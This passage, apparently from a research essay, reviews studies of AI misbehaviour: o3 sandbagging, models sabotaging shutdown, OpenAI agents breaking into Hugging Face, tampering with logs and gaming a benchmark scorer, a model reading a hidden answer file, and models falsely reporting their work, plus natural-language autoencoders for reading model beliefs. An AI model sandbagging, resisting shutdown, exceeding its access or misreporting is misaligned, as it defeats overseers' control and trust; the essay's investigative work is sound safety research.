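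A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed. That study had varied the consequence of a high score, and o3 did not sandbag when the consequence was unrelated to its own future, such as an updated spreadsheet or a change in EU regulation. The researcher argued that if o3 were only confused about whether to score well, it should have sandbagged in those cases too.

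The forensics researchers replied that the result was also compatible with confusion, because only a consequence about deployment would conflict with the prompt's sentence about deployment. The critic then produced data from prompts without that sentence. With the original consequence, the gap in o3's accuracy was still about 10 percentage points, while the unrelated consequences produced no significant gap. The forensics researchers accepted that this answered their objection. They regretted how strongly they had worded their conclusion about o3, whose full chain of thought they had never seen, but stood by their conclusion about R1.

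Both sets of results on o3 could be right. Suppose o3 sandbags only if a high score would affect its future and the instructions can also be read as allowing a low score. Then either clarifying the instructions or making the consequence harmless would stop the sandbagging. The edits show that the behaviour depended on something they changed, but not that confusion was enough to produce it. The critic claimed only that the consequences explain some of o3's sandbagging, not that o3 wants to preserve itself.

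The critic also warned that investigators can almost always find some combination of edits that makes misbehaviour disappear, and could use it to excuse a model that was not confused. The forensics researchers answered that they had designed the edits for R1 and then applied them to o3 unchanged. This makes it unlikely that they just searched until something worked on o3. It doesn't answer the critic's other concern, that a model may talk itself into believing that the user wants what it was already inclined to do. If models do this, a confused chain of thought is weak evidence that the confusion was innocent.

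### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would shut down their machine. One of them, o3, often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the prompt had told it to allow the shutdown.

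Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a response to Palisade's claim, attributes the resistance of Gemini 2.5 Pro to confusion about which instruction took priority. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini ran the command immediately, so even looking through the files first counted as resistance. By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no advance warning, in 84% when the prompt warned of a possible shutdown and told it to comply, and in every run when the prompt gave the shutdown priority.

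Two further tests addressed the idea that Gemini wanted to survive. This table compares the results with what three explanations predict.

| Test | Wish to survive for its own sake | Drive to finish the task | Unclear instructions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says that shutdown takes priority | Some resistance | None, if instructions outweigh the task | None | 100% |
| The prompt adds that the model will be wiped and replaced | More resistance | No change | No change | 100% |
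| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | Some resistance | None | None | 100% |

o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each test. These results count against a strong wish to survive. They don't rule out a weak one, as the researchers acknowledge, and with no failures in 1,000 runs the true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%. Gemini's chain of thought also suggested that it sometimes took the shutdown message for part of a puzzle, in which case the threat of replacement may not have been a serious test.

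The other two explanations make the same predictions in all three tests, so the experiments can't distinguish a model that is unsure which instruction takes priority from one that is reluctant to leave a task unfinished but obeys a clear order.

While Google DeepMind was preparing its results, Palisade published a follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Clearer instructions had reduced resistance but not ended it, even when the prompt said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompt, which had also told the model to keep running the command and not to worry about the maths problems. This addition may explain the difference, either because it removed the last of the confusion or because it made finishing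 the task less important.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish a simple task. The results depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions.

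The two groups now mostly agree on the cause. A Palisade researcher wrote that they and Neel Nanda, whose team did the Google DeepMind study, both attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive.

People still disagree about how much to worry about such a drive. A commenter on Google DeepMind's study argued that this reasoning is what makes capable AI systems dangerous, since being switched off would interfere with almost any task. A clear instruction can override the reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the models had reasoned only about one task, and that the case was no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. To make progress, researchers would have to test the same models with other tasks and obstacles.

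### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The forensics cases come from artificial environments that researchers can run repeatedly with small changes, which may be impossible after a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

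METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and reached a different conclusion in August. It found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The order of events is the best evidence for this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents went on coordinating after they had found the answers.

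The incident included something like a natural experiment, because the agents continued the behaviour after they had the answers. If they had wanted only the answers, they should have stopped. METR also found that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent interested only in its own answer would have no reason to do.

This evidence refutes the simple account that the agents were looking for answers, but not the broader claim that they were trying to get their solutions accepted. A reader of the investigation suggested that the agents may have thought answers were not enough because they expected a check on how they got them. ExploitGym's public scoring code has such a check, which penalises a solution if the agent first saw the answer in an unintended way. OpenAI's version may or may not have included it.

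The investigators could not test this by changing the situation, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it. They also had too little time to read all the transcripts themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst did not clearly say that an agent had acted deceptively. The finding about the scorer doesn't depend on a single transcript, but it concerns only the agents' immediate purpose, not how training gave them such a strong tendency to pursue it.

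### A belief that behaviour doesn't reveal

Researchers may not be able to establish what a model believed, even when they can run it as often as they like. In another forensics case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by guessing. A program labelled each guess too high or too low, but the label was correct only 70% of the time. The program's code showed which file contained the number, and the model read that file in 76.8% of runs.

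The researchers wanted to know whether the model thought it was cheating. When they asked it after such a run whether reading the file had been legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they described the same act as someone else's. The model could evidently recognise the act as illegitimate, but this doesn't show that it did so during the run. It may have been justifying itself afterwards. *Model Incrimination* argues that the model did not believe it was going against the user's wishes, because the researchers found no sign of such a belief, but concedes that confounding factors limit confidence in this conclusion.

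### How natural-language autoencoders work

Reading a model's beliefs from its activations would help researchers, and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to make this possible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains them.

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training has two stages:

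1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages and writes down what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
2. The two models then train together without Claude's guesses. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately from its text.

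The first stage is necessary because without it the verbaliser produces nonsense. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text, $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. Anthropic's NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

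This formula rewards the verbaliser for any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the text is true.

### Editing the description

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

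Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two, and added it to the model's real activation at that position:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

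The result shows that the edited direction can influence the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of an activation in the system prompt, and made the corresponding change to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had a smaller effect.

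The edited text did not name an odd number, so the edit can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured the model's "latent belief" about the situation. The experiment supports the claim that information about the reward affected the choice. But a general signal that even numbers are bad might have had the same effect, and a random change doesn't test for that. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

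### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For instance, one description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were. Training did not make false claims less common.

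Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. Recurring claims were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a check on individual claims.

All of these checks use claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, unlike claims about what the model was planning or suspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbaliser might even make its own inferences and describe something that was never in the activation.

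In 2026, other researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the guesses it first learns from. They trained NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and varied the instructions to Claude, which wrote the guesses. In one version, Claude ended every guess with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA at first repeated this every time, but the second stage of training removed it completely. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, and the second stage removed almost every reference to the city. Training tends to remove sentiments that don't help to rebuild the activation, because they take up space.

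The result was much worse when they told Claude to make its guesses false.

| Claude's guesses | FVE after training | True claims before second stage | True claims after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, though more than 99% of the second one's claims were false. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. With normal guesses, the second stage made the descriptions less accurate.

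The researchers suggest that the reconstructor may need only a few correct details. Even when Claude lied, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The final paragraph of Claude's normal guesses describes that word, and an NLA trained only on those final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims might also follow a regular pattern that the reconstructor can decode.

These experiments show that the training objective can't be relied on to correct a bad start, so the evidence for any particular reading has to come from somewhere else. They don't show that 99% of what Anthropic's NLAs produce could be false, because they used one small model and little training data, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's.

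### What Anthropic's system cards claim a model knew

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the results of its safety tests. The audits behind these cards now include NLA readings, along with claims about what a model knew or believed, or how it viewed something.

In one example from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are short stored programs. It used a macro anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the model "views its variable assignment as a trick to mislead the grader".

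The script alone shows that the statement was false, but not that the model wrote it to deceive a grader. Apart from the NLA's reading, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evidence of that intent is indirect. Their experiment with odd and even numbers shows that unstated information about a reward can affect an answer, but it used a different model and an artificial task. A more direct test would be to tell Mythos Preview that no one will grade the script, or to edit the NLA's description of the grader, and see whether the false line disappears.

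In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output indicated that the model had already worked out 491. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and outweighed those for the tool's result.

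The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test whether the model intended to mislead the user.

They did the most work on the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They acknowledge that they can't check this directly, because nobody can observe the model's true belief. Instead, they made three changes that should affect such a belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly:

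- **Real use or test:** the descriptions mentioned testing in only 4% of transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering:** adding a direction associated with being tested to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism:** when Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences could be chance.

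The first and third results could also arise if the NLA merely recognised text that looks like a test. That can't explain the second result, because the prompts stayed the same. But the researchers had derived the direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the NLA may have detected the idea of testing in the activations without showing that the model believed it was being tested. Evidence that the same reading predicts a change in behaviour would bring the claim closer to what people usually mean by a belief. Karvonen and colleagues found that using an NLA didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits, although they studied simpler behaviours.

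Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still conclude that NLAs can detect unstated awareness of being tested, but they caution that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. In an evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response. They recommend using the rates to compare evaluations or conditions, and using individual descriptions to form hypotheses that other methods can test. By that standard, the reading of Mythos Preview's script is a good reason to investigate whether the model was trying to deceive a grader, but does not yet establish that it was.
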